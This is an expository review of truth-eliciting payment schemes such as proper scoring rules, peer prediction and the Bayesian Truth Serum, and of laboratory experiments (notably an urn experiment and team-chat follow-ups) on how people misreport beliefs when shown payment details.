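# How truth-eliciting scoring mechanisms have performed with human respondents

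## How the three mechanisms are meant to reward truth

Truth-eliciting scoring mechanisms are payment schemes for questions on which only the respondent knows what she honestly thinks. A formula sets her pay so that, in theory, she expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. There are three main designs. A proper scoring rule pays for a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Peer prediction pays a respondent by how well her report predicts other people's reports, with no answer key. The Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) is a survey scoring method that pays for answers more common than respondents collectively predicted, and for accurate predictions of others' answers. The proofs behind all three concern ideal reasoners, so only experiments can show how people respond to these payments. The same formulas can also score AI agents, whose answers people often cannot check.

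Respondents usually receive a flat payment, a fixed sum that does not depend on their answer. A careful opinion takes time and attention, but a respondent on a flat payment earns the same without them. She may also have reasons to misreport her opinion. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) mentions raters who would rather be nice, who fear retaliation or who have a stake in the result.

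How much a scoring formula can help depends on whether the person paying will ever learn the truth. A firm that asks a manager to forecast next quarter's demand will know the demand when the quarter ends. Researchers who ask patients in a drug trial whether they drank alcohol may have no other way to find out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for this harder situation and adds less obvious cases, such as the effect of a policy that nobody adopted, or the risk of a catastrophe after which no expert would care about being paid.

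### When the outcome will be seen

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a weather forecaster who ends up "hedging" or "playing the system" because he can often work out how a forecast will affect his score more easily than he can analyse the weather. Brier proposed asking for probabilities and penalising the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

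For a yes-or-no event, Brier's penalty turns into a payment known as the quadratic rule. The forecaster reports a probability q and receives, say in dollars:

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it does not

Suppose she really believes that the probability is p. Her expected payment is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

Her report q appears only in the last term, which subtracts a square that is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Her expected payment is therefore highest when she reports honestly, and a misreport lowers it by exactly (p − q)².

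Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the forecaster received q dollars if the event happened and 1 − q dollars if it did not. With a true belief of 70%, she would claim certainty, because she would expect 70 cents from doing so and only 58 cents from an honest report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if the forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, and its drawback is that the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

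The quadratic rule always gives an incentive to be honest, but a report close to the true belief loses only pennies unless the stakes are large. With a true belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected value of 79 cents. Reporting 80% is worth 78 cents, and reporting 50%, which takes no thought, is still worth 75. The difference is also small in Brier's own illustration, where it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have had a penalty of 0.42 by saying 30% every day and 0.44 by saying 20%.

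The person paying does not have to check every forecast. Lehmann points out that checking only with some probability scales down the expected payment but doesn't change which report is best. For example, one could pay people for their beliefs about whether ten published studies would replicate, as long as there was some chance that a replication would be attempted.

All of this assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment. In the example, an honest report of 70% pays 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it does not, while a report of 50% pays 75 cents either way. A cautious forecaster may well shift her report towards 50%. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, for instance, her best report is about 65%. The standard solution is a binarized scoring rule, in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that attitudes to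 risk should not matter.

### Paying for agreement

When no outcome will ever be available to check a respondent's report against, a mechanism can compare it with another person's report instead. Output agreement pays her when the two match. In the simple version described in *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), she gets a fixed sum C for a match and nothing otherwise. Lehmann traces the idea to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players saw the same image and scored when they gave it the same label. A major advantage of the scheme is that it is easy to explain.

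But a player in such a game does best by guessing what the other will say. Lehmann's example is a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that her partner will should type "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx". The scheme therefore rewards players for reporting common knowledge and fails to collect what only a few people know.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a numerical example. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Of the people who try a high-quality product, 85% have a good experience, compared with 45% of those who try a low-quality one, so 65% of all experiences are good. A rater who has a bad experience has some evidence that the quality is low, but by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) she should still think it 54% likely that the next rater's experience was good. If she is rewarded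 only for matching the next rater's report, she will say "good" despite her own bad experience.

Output agreement works only if a respondent believes that whatever she observes is also the single most likely observation for her peer. Faltings and colleagues give an example where this condition is reasonable, in which people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same hour. The condition fails when a buyer suspects that she got a bad specimen of a popular product, which is the kind of report a review site would want.

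### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues kept the comparison with a peer but changed what the rater is paid for. She reports only whether her experience was good or bad. From her report, the centre, their term for whoever runs the scheme, calculates how likely another rater, the reference rater, is to report a good or bad experience. It then treats that probability as her forecast and uses a proper scoring rule to score it against the reference rater's actual report.

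In the example, the centre turns a report of "bad" into a forecast of 54% that the reference rater will say "good", and a report of "good" into a forecast of 71%. A rater who had a bad experience believes the probability is 54%, so under the quadratic rule a false report would cost her (0.54 − 0.71)², or about 3 cents on a scale of one dollar. Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic rule, under which honesty also scores better, with an expected score of −0.69 for the honest report and −0.75 for the false one. The rater need not do this arithmetic, but she does need to trust the centre to do it properly and to believe that the reference rater is honest.

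Peer prediction also assumes a common prior, meaning that all respondents held the same beliefs before receiving their private signals. A private signal is what a respondent alone has observed or believes, in this case her experience of the product. To calculate the scores, the centre must know the common prior, which here covers how common good products are and how often each sort of product pleases people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. That seems reasonable for a site with a long history, but it is much less reasonable for a new grant programme, which they give as an example of a case where reviewers and officials may start with different beliefs.

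Under the quadratic rule, a rater may earn more by lying if the mechanism's figures don't match her beliefs. She is in effect choosing between two preset forecasts, 54% if she reports "bad" and 71% if she reports "good", and she expects to earn more from whichever is closer to her own belief. Suppose that after a bad experience she still thinks, for reasons the centre doesn't know, that the next rater has a 65% chance of a good one. She then expects to earn more by reporting "good". Miller and colleagues would let raters state such extra beliefs separately, preferably before they try the product. This solves the problem in theory but complicates the questionnaire.

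### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced a method that doesn't require the centre to know the prior. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. Her score is the sum of two parts.

The information score depends on the answer that she gave:

ln(actual share of that answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

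The prediction score depends on her predictions. For each possible answer, the centre computes

actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share)

and adds up the results. The sum is zero if her predictions were exactly right, and negative otherwise.

If 30% of respondents in a large survey answer yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions for yes was 20%, everyone who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The other 70% said no, for which the geometric mean was 78%, so they get ln(0.70/0.78), or about −0.11. (The two means add up to less than 100% because a geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever the predictions differ.) Yes scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because more people gave it than the group predicted. On the prediction score, a respondent who predicted 20% yes and 80% no loses about 0.03, while one who predicted the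 actual 30% and 70% loses nothing.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses a survey question about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why a respondent should expect her true answer to be more common than predicted. A woman who has exaggerated her deductions treats her own conduct as evidence about other people, so she thinks the practice is more common than an honest taxpayer does. She also realises that honest taxpayers make lower estimates than she does. The collective prediction mixes the two groups' estimates, so she concludes that it will be too low and that "yes" will be more common than predicted. An honest taxpayer reasons the same way about "no", and neither has to think she is in the majority.

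*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a numerical example. A respondent whose true answer is yes expects 76% of the others to share it. She knows that someone whose true answer is no would expect only 34% to say yes, and she calculates that the geometric mean of everyone's predictions will be about 63%. In a very large sample, her honest yes has an expected information score of ln(0.764/0.631) = 0.19, while a false no would have −0.24.

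The incentive to answer truthfully depends on people treating their own views as evidence about others, a tendency psychologists have studied extensively. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, who asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing also gave higher estimates of how many others would be. The finding became known as "false consensus", which implies an error, but Dawes later argued that learning from a sample of one is rational. BTS depends more on the direction of the effect, and on whether respondents expect it in one another, than on whether it is rational.

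### Two later variants

Prelec's theorem applies to large samples, and how large they must be depends on the prior, which the centre does not know. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that, with the beliefs of the last example but only three respondents, an honest yes has an expected total score of −0.45 and a false no has one of 0.30, so the formula rewards lying. Their variant for yes-or-no questions, Robust BTS, works with as few as three respondents. The centre takes a second respondent's prediction y, raises it by the smaller of y and 1 − y if the first respondent answered yes, and lowers it by the same amount if she answered no. It then uses the quadratic rule to score both this adjusted figure and the first respondent's own prediction against a third respondent's answer.

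The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues requires no prediction. The centre publishes each answer's share R of earlier reports and pays C/R, where C is a constant, when a respondent's report matches a peer's. A match on an answer with a 10% share therefore pays five times as much as a match on one with a 50% share. Honest reporting gives the highest expected payment if making an observation raises the probability that a peer observed the same thing by a larger proportion than it raises the probability of any other observation. In the product example, with C set at 1 and published shares of 65% for "good" and 35% for "bad", the rater with the bad experience expects 1.33 from reporting "bad" and 0.82 from reporting "good".

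### A best reply, or one equilibrium among several

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster's payment does not depend on anyone else's report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever other people do, at least for a risk-neutral forecaster. For this reason, Lehmann holds that nobody should use peer-based schemes where the truth will become available.

When a respondent's payment depends on other people's reports, so does the respondent's best report. Miller and colleagues, Prelec and their successors proved that a truthful equilibrium exists, in which everyone reports truthfully and nobody expects to gain by being the only one to change. This is much weaker than a guarantee that truth is the best report whatever others do. A scheme may have other equilibria too, and the proof gives respondents no basis for choosing among them. The worst for the person paying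 is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports ignore the private signals.

In the product example, raters might all report honestly, or they might all say "good" or all say "bad" without trying the product. With C set at 1 and the published shares held at 65% and 35%, each rater can expect the following payment in each case.

| Scheme | All honest | All say "good" | All say "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
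| Output agreement | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction, quadratic rule | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 1.18 | 1.54 | 2.86 |

Both kinds of uniform answer are equilibria in all three schemes, since a lone dissenter would earn less. With these figures, honest reporting is not an equilibrium under output agreement. All but one of the uniform answers pay better than honesty, and raters can give them without looking. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing using the Peer Truth Serum* (2016), call it obvious that under simple consistency payments workers do best by all giving the same answer without solving the task.

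BTS is harder to exploit in this way. Weaver and Prelec note that it makes a survey a zero-sum contest, so no joint plan can raise the average score. But a joint plan need not lower it either. If everyone in a large sample answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin and predicted an even split, each answer would be about as common as predicted, so everyone would score roughly zero and nobody could do better by thinking about the question.

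However, strangers who cannot talk to one another have to guess which empty answer the others will choose, whereas they all know what an honest answer is. Organizers can also make collusion harder. Von Ahn and Dabbish paired players at random for each image and banned some words. Miller and colleagues proposed choosing the reference rater at random after the reports are in, and funding each rater's payment out of another's so that the raters could not all gain at once. Whether such measures are enough depends on how easily people find the empty answers.

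### What the proofs take for granted about people

A scheme is behaviourally incentive compatible if its incentives lead real people, and not only ideal reasoners, to report truthfully. A scheme with a correct proof may still lack this property, because the proofs rest on five assumptions that people might not meet.

- Respondents share a common prior. The quadratic rule does not need this, but the peer-based schemes do in one form or another. Taken strictly, it implies under BTS that people who give the same answer also make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec concede that in practice the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably, and they doubt that anyone has a "prior" untouched by her own opinion.

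- Respondents understand the payment, or at least trust someone who tells them that honesty pays. Brier already put most of the early criticism of his score down to people not understanding it. Miller and colleagues expect few raters to check the mathematics, and they foresee a further difficulty. An honest rater will sometimes lose money by bad luck, and she may blame her honesty for it.

- Respondents do not coordinate on empty answers. They need not conspire to do so. It is enough that each of them thinks one answer the obvious choice and expects the others to think the same.

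- Respondents are neutral towards risk, or payment in chances of a prize makes them act as if they were. The second possibility brings back the need for understanding, because a lottery is one more thing to explain. Miller and colleagues read the experiments available to them as showing that the device helps, though not perfectly, and that it helps most when raters have a good grasp of the procedure.

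- The payment covers the cost of effort. Take a forecaster who starts at 50% and who would move to either 70% or 30% if she studied the question. Under the quadratic rule, study raises her expected payment from 75 cents to 79. If the work is worth 40 cents to her, the scale has to exceed ten dollars before she will bother. The centre can multiply all payments by any positive number without disturbing the incentive to be honest, so in theory this is only a question of budget. The same multiplier has to outweigh whatever a respondent stands to gain from a false answer.

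## Laboratory tests of proper scoring rules

Someone who reports a 70% chance of rain may believe 70%, or may believe 85% and have shaded the report. An experimenter can't tell which, because the report is the only evidence of the person's belief. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by telling participants the exact chance of some event, for example that a computer has picked a red urn rather than a blue one. Participants then report that chance and earn money according to a scoring rule. Anyone who understands the task and wants to earn the most should report the number they were given.

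### Reports that drift towards 50%

Under the quadratic rule, participants tended to report probabilities too close to 50%. Economists came to blame risk aversion, since a cautious person can make her payment more certain by moving her report toward 50% (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*). Armantier and Treich (2013) predicted this pattern for risk-averse people and then observed it, according to Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods* (updated March 2026).

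Experimenters can measure each person's attitude to risk and correct her report afterwards, as Offerman and colleagues did in 2009. They can also keep payments so small that risk hardly matters, though this gives people less reason to think about their answers. The binarized scoring rule became more popular than either method.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, gave the rule a simple form. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter calculates the participant's squared error, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. She wins the larger prize if her error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. An error of 0.04 therefore gives her a 96% chance of winning the larger prize. Because she can receive only two amounts, she should want to maximize her overall chance of winning the larger one, which she does by reporting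 honestly.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports came closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each participant faced only one of the two rules. But these results only compare the two rules, and many people may still misreport under the better one.

### The urn experiment

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarized rule works with people as well as it does in theory. They proposed two deliberately weak conditions for behavioural incentive compatibility. First, telling people what the payments are should make their reports more truthful. Second, if people choose directly among the payments on offer, without any question about beliefs, most of them should choose the one that is best in theory.

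The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a student saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, say three in ten, that the computer had selected the red one. The student moved a slider to report how likely red was, then saw two balls drawn one at a time from the selected urn and revised the report after each. Every student read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning the $8 prize. All versions used the same payment rule and differed only in what students knew about it.

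- In the Information treatment, students read a short description of the rule. As they moved the slider, the screen showed their chance of winning with either urn, and after each round it showed the chance they had earned.
- The calculator treatment added a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance of winning.
- In the No-Information treatment, students saw no description and no numbers beyond the size of the prize.
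- The Feedback treatment began in the same way as No-Information, but after each round students saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned.
- The Description treatment gave them the short description of the rule without any numbers.

Danz and colleagues focused on the first report in each round, which required no calculation. They counted any departure from the stated chance as a false report. The table gives false reports as a percentage of all first reports of the relevant kind. Its last three columns cover only rounds in which the stated chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

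| Treatment | All rounds | Stated chance 50% | Other chances | Shifted towards 50% | Shifted towards the nearer of 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No-Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
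| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

Students who were shown the payments misreported probabilities other than 50% more than half the time, even though they had just read them. Only 15% of these students reported the stated probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in the No-Information treatment. Imprecise use of the slider explains little of this. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and even if errors of up to five points count as correct, the misreporting rate for probabilities other than 50% is still 40.6%.

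In the Feedback treatment, the same group of people went from the No-Information rate of false reports to the Information rate within four rounds. Danz and colleagues' breakdown of the last two rounds shows about three times as many false reports moving towards the nearer extreme as towards 50%. This fits poorly with their interpretation of the treatment as further evidence of a bias towards the centre. Feedback on the payments clearly made reports worse, but the drift towards 50% is clear only when people could watch the payments change as they chose.

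To test the second condition, Danz and colleagues gave 162 other participants a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue. Each pair matched a possible report under the binarized rule, but the task didn't mention beliefs. Participants knew the chance that the red ticket would be the one that counted, either 20% or 30%. They weren't told which pair was best, and the payments alone didn't lead most of them to choose the one with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair nearer the centre than the best one and 19.8% chose one nearer the extreme. When it had a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%.

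### Why seeing the payments made reports worse

Suppose the chance of red is 80%. The binarized rule then offers a student the following chances of winning the $8.

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The overall figure is 84% for an honest report (0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36) and 83% for a report of 70% (0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 51). In the Information treatment, students saw the two middle columns on the screen but not the last one.

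The incentive to be honest was very weak in the experiment by Danz and colleagues. A report that was ten points off lowered the chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. Only one of the three reports was paid in two of the ten rounds, so each report had a one-in-fifteen chance of counting and the expected loss was about half a cent. A different formula wouldn't help much. Healy proves that among rules that pay in chances of a single prize, the quadratic rule has the strongest guaranteed penalty for small misreports, so any other formula penalizes them less for at least some beliefs.

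Weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, however, because students in the No-Information treatment faced the same incentives and did much better. When the penalty is small, respondents lose little by misreporting, but they still need a reason to do it.

Confusion might explain some of the false reports. Some students may not have understood what they were supposed to report, but that problem should have been just as common in the No-Information treatment, where about 20% of reports on chances other than 50% were false. Others may have understood the question but failed to combine the two winning chances correctly. The calculator did this for them and cut false reports on those chances from 52.8% to 39.8%. Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports in the Information treatment came from the task itself, about 25% from failing to combine the chances, and the remaining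 37% from some other feature of the payments. They call the split rough. It assumes that the calculator had no other effect, but students had to type their true belief into it, which may also have reminded them to report that belief.

The remaining cause could be hedging. A student who believes red is 80% likely but reports 70% lowers her chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. This looks attractive unless she remembers that red is four times as likely. The temptation grows as the belief becomes more certain. Someone who is 99% sure of red can report 89% and raise her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, while lowering it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the urn is red. Some students described hedging in this way. One stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize either way. Another thought that staying at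 50% would make the most money. The two reports would look identical in the data, although the second reflects a mistake rather than a preference for safety.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports. Theory rules it out under the binarized rule, and the students' choices between gambles and sure amounts of money didn't predict who would misreport. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule online, with 60 people in each group. False reports were again more common among people who saw the payments (39.2%) than among those who didn't (25.6%), and attitudes to risk again didn't predict who would misreport. This casts some doubt on the older view that risk aversion causes the drift under the quadratic rule.

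Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that the lopsided trade-off that makes hedging look attractive exists under every proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one. Suppose someone believes red is 80% likely and considers shifting her report slightly toward blue. For honesty to be her best report, the gain if blue occurs and the loss if red occurs must cancel out once weighted by their probabilities. The gain has a weight of 0.2 and the loss a weight of 0.8, so the gain has to be four times as large. A designer can hide this trade-off or present it differently, but can't remove it.

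### A bias large enough to change a conclusion

Researchers usually collect beliefs to explain something else, so a modest bias might not matter. Danz and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning.

In the repetition, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, added up two-digit numbers for two minutes, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. They then chose which scheme to work under. Finally, they reported how likely they were to have come first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, and the binarized rule determined whether they won $4. One group saw how each possible report would affect their chances of winning,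 and the other didn't.

Among the 74 students who didn't see the payments, women rated their chance of having come first 15 percentage points lower than equally performing men. They were also 26 points less likely to choose the tournament, and adjusting for confidence reduced this gap to 15 points. These results match the original study. Among the 68 who did see the payments, the confidence gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The gap in choosing the tournament was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after it. From this group alone, a researcher would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident and that confidence had nothing to do with the difference in competing.

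The pull towards the centre explains how this could happen. When men didn't see the payments, their reports were further from an even spread over the four ranks than women's, so they had further to move. If a fraction α of all reports shifts to the same central value, the measured difference between two groups shrinks to (1 − α) times its true size. A control variable that has lost much of its variation this way also explains less, and the part of the gender gap it leaves unexplained looks like a taste for competition.

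These samples are small, though. The confidence gaps of 15 and 4 points have standard errors of about 5 and 6, so the 11-point difference between them has a standard error of about 8 and could be due to chance alone. Other evidence makes the paper's explanation more likely than chance. The direction of the change had been predicted from the urn results, and a later study of 263 people by Recalde and Vesterlund, which used the original and much simpler belief question, again found that women were less confident and that confidence explained part of the gap.

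### Whether payment helps at all

Older studies mostly favoured paying for beliefs. Danz and colleagues cite work by Gächter and Renner, by Wang, and by Trautmann and van de Kuilen in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, unpaid reports varied more than paid ones. Palfrey and Wang (2009) found that people forecast play in games better under proper rules than under an improper one. Among the exceptions, Offerman and Sonnemans (2004) found that the quadratic rule did no better than a flat payment. Schotter and Trevino (2013) surveyed this literature in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* and concluded that beliefs collected in laboratories are meaningful despite some problems.

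Danz and colleagues paid every student in the urn experiment by the binarized rule, including those in the No-Information treatment. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of knowing the payments in detail, not the effect of being paid, so it contradicts these findings less directly than it may seem to. Payment could make people more careful even if seeing the payment details distorted their reports.

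*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The online experiment compared simple unpaid questions with the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In that mechanism, a participant states a probability and a computer draws another at random. If the computer's number is higher, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if the event happens. She does best to state her true belief, because she then always gets the bet she thinks is better.

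The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid questions did, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* adds that people took longer over both paid methods and found them harder. Skill with probabilities and extra effort helped participants under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule, which suggests that recruiting more numerate participants may not fix the binarized rule. Similarly, in the urn experiment, a test of reflective thinking predicted accuracy only among students who had the calculator.

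Follow-ups to the urn experiment have added little new evidence. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre using the original data. This makes an error in the analysis less likely but does not show that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new test in which people at a conference would report the chances of various outcomes in the UK National Lottery, with or without information on the payments. He recruited only eight of the 140 participants he had hoped for.

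A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), distinguishes indirect tests, which look at what people report under a rule, from direct tests, which look at how they respond to its payments alone. It concludes that the most popular methods of collecting beliefs discourage truthful reports. According to *Data and Code for: Evaluating behavioral incentive compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), the review's figures use data from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's own urn experiment and from experiments by Offerman and colleagues, Hossain and Okui, and Erkal and colleagues. The last two had been the main experimental support for the binarized rule. Even so, the evidence that the binarized rule beats the quadratic rule is compatible with the evidence that it does not elicit fully honest reports.

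### Simpler displays and simpler rules

Healy and Kagel obtained much better reports from the binarized rule than Danz and colleagues did. Their participants, from Ohio State University, answered eleven questions alone and the same eleven in teams of two. Team members had to agree on a report by typed chat, so the experimenters could check whether people talked each other into a false one. The question closest to the urn task was about a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red. Under the binarized rule, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported 60% on this question, and 84.8% correctly reported 50% for the chance of heads in a coin flip. Among people who saw no details of the payments, 92.1% were correct about the jar and 93.7% about the coin.

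The chats contained little sign of deliberate misreporting on questions like these. Of 61 teams under the binarized rule, 18 experimented with the on-screen calculator or departed from a stated belief at least once, but mostly on hard questions or matters of opinion. Healy and Kagel conclude that such people were confused or overwhelmed rather than gaming the payments.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the students in Pittsburgh did so much worse because of the screen design. The Pittsburgh students used a slider, which makes it easy to give inexact answers, and the true probability appeared in small print while the payment figures changed with every movement. In Ohio, people typed a number. The slider cannot explain the main result, since students in the No-Information treatment used the same one and seldom drifted towards 50%. The changing payment figures are a more plausible explanation, and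 if they are the cause, the problem is partly how the experimenter presents the rule. Healy and Kagel's easy questions also had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little room for a pull towards the centre, whereas the largest distortions in Pittsburgh came at 20% and 80%.

They followed this up online with about 100 people in each of five groups. Some saw details of the payments on every decision screen, some read them only in the instructions and some never saw them. According to Healy's notes, 86% of people under the binarized rule passed a comprehension test when the details were on the decision screens, and 95% passed when they were only in the instructions. Among those who never saw the details, 98% passed. Healy and Kagel conclude that the findings of Danz and colleagues are sensitive to the interface, and that hiding the payments altogether does no harm but isn't necessary. The Description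 treatment in Pittsburgh is consistent with this, since a short account of the rule without numbers led to few more false reports than no account at all.

Healy and Kagel also recommend a different payment method, the price list. It has 100 rows, and in each row the participant chooses between winning $8 if the event happens and winning $8 with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. If she thinks the event is 60% likely, she should prefer the event up to about row 60 and the fixed chance after that. The computer picks one row at random and gives her what she chose there. To see why she should answer truthfully, she only needs to notice that a false switching point would leave her with the worse option in some rows. She doesn't have to combine the chances of two outcomes. The drawback is that a misreport lowers her expected winnings only half as much as under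 the binarized rule.

In practice, the price list did about as well as the binarized rule. With the price list, 91.7% of individuals answered the jar question correctly, slightly fewer than with the binarized rule, but it did better on the coin question. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of advice for experimenters, Healy still recommends price lists for probabilities. He recommends explaining the list in the instructions or in an optional window and having participants type in a number.

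Healy and Kagel tested a linear rule, under which the chance of winning equals the probability reported for whatever happens, so respondents do best by claiming certainty even when they are unsure. On the jar question, a report of 100% would have won 60% of the time and an honest report of 60% would have won 52% of the time. Yet 89.8% of individuals and every team reported 60%. Nelson and Bessler (1989) had found that reports under a linear rule and a proper rule were alike at first and diverged only in later rounds, so people may need practice before they exploit an improper rule. Healy and Kagel think that an aversion to lying also helps explain the honest reports. Honest reports under a proper scoring rule are therefore weak evidence that the rule produced them, because many of the same people may be honest even under a rule that rewards lying.

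Another approach is to ask participants for less information. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome a participant thinks most likely and paying her if she is right, as Niederle and Vesterlund did when they paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank. If a theory predicts that people will act once they think an event more than 30% likely, a researcher can ask only whether their belief is above 30%. Such questions are easy to explain and leave less room to hedge, and a wrong answer can cost noticeably more than half a cent. For numerical quantities such as a test score, Healy recommends paying $10 for a guess that is correct or within a set distance of the truth. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) had people make several point predictions of a number instead of assigning probabilities to ranges, and found the method faster and easier for participants. These simpler questions usually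 measure beliefs less precisely, since a person who names red as the more likely urn may think it 55% or 95% likely.

### Beliefs that people form themselves

A known probability lets an experimenter separate what people report from what they believe, which is impossible with almost any belief of practical interest. Even so, a false report in such a test need not be a response to the payments. Healy and Kagel object that the question is so easy that people who have just read that the chance is 60% may suspect a trick when asked to state it. Comparing groups such as Information and No-Information deals with this objection fairly well, because the question is equally odd for both.

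Effort is harder to allow for. Outside the laboratory, one reason to pay for a forecast is to make the forecaster think, but participants in these tests already have the answer. Payment can distract them or lead them to hedge, but it can hardly improve their answers. The success of unpaid questions in the study by Banko-Ferran and colleagues therefore doesn't show that unpaid forecasts of an election or a company's sales would be as good as paid ones. Participants in these tests also have no reason of their own to lie, unlike a manager whose budget depends on her forecast.

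The later reports in the urn experiment are a little closer to ordinary beliefs, because students had to work out for themselves what the coloured balls implied. Excluding cases in which a ball made the answer certain, they gave the exact answer from Bayes' rule only 6.9% of the time, so Danz and colleagues counted reports more than 15 points away from it. These made up 33% of reports in the Information treatment and between 25% and 28% in most of the others. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and the extremes, 11.6% of reports in the Information treatment were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the No-Information treatment. The distortion was smaller relative to people's other errors in this harder task, but it remained. Healy and Kagel's results on hard questions are mixed. On a Bayesian question with a single clue, 73.1% of teams that saw no payment details got the answer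 wrong, compared with 59.5% under the binarized rule. But on a question about the average of three possible outcomes, 17.9% of teams without the details were wrong, compared with 45.7% under the binarized rule.

A known probability also gives people a precise number to report, which they may lack elsewhere. In the abstract of a talk on the team experiment, Healy says that participants often don't form a precise belief, and Danz and colleagues question whether researchers should assume that they do. One of Healy and Kagel's teams had to judge how likely other students were to know the capital of Australia. A member had earlier answered 90% because the students attended a prestigious university. The pair then tried higher numbers, saw on the screen that 100 gave the highest chance of winning, and submitted it.

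## Proper scoring rules among forecasters and students

A weather forecaster has advantages over the students in the urn experiment because she makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year and usually learns within a day whether it rained. Researchers can't observe what she believed, so they compare her reports with the outcomes. She is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she says 70%, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

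A forecaster can be well calibrated without reporting what she believes. Suppose it rains on only 80% of the days when she privately feels 90% sure. If she hedges and reports 80% on those days, she will look perfectly calibrated. A pull towards the centre like the one in the laboratory could therefore go unnoticed among overconfident people.

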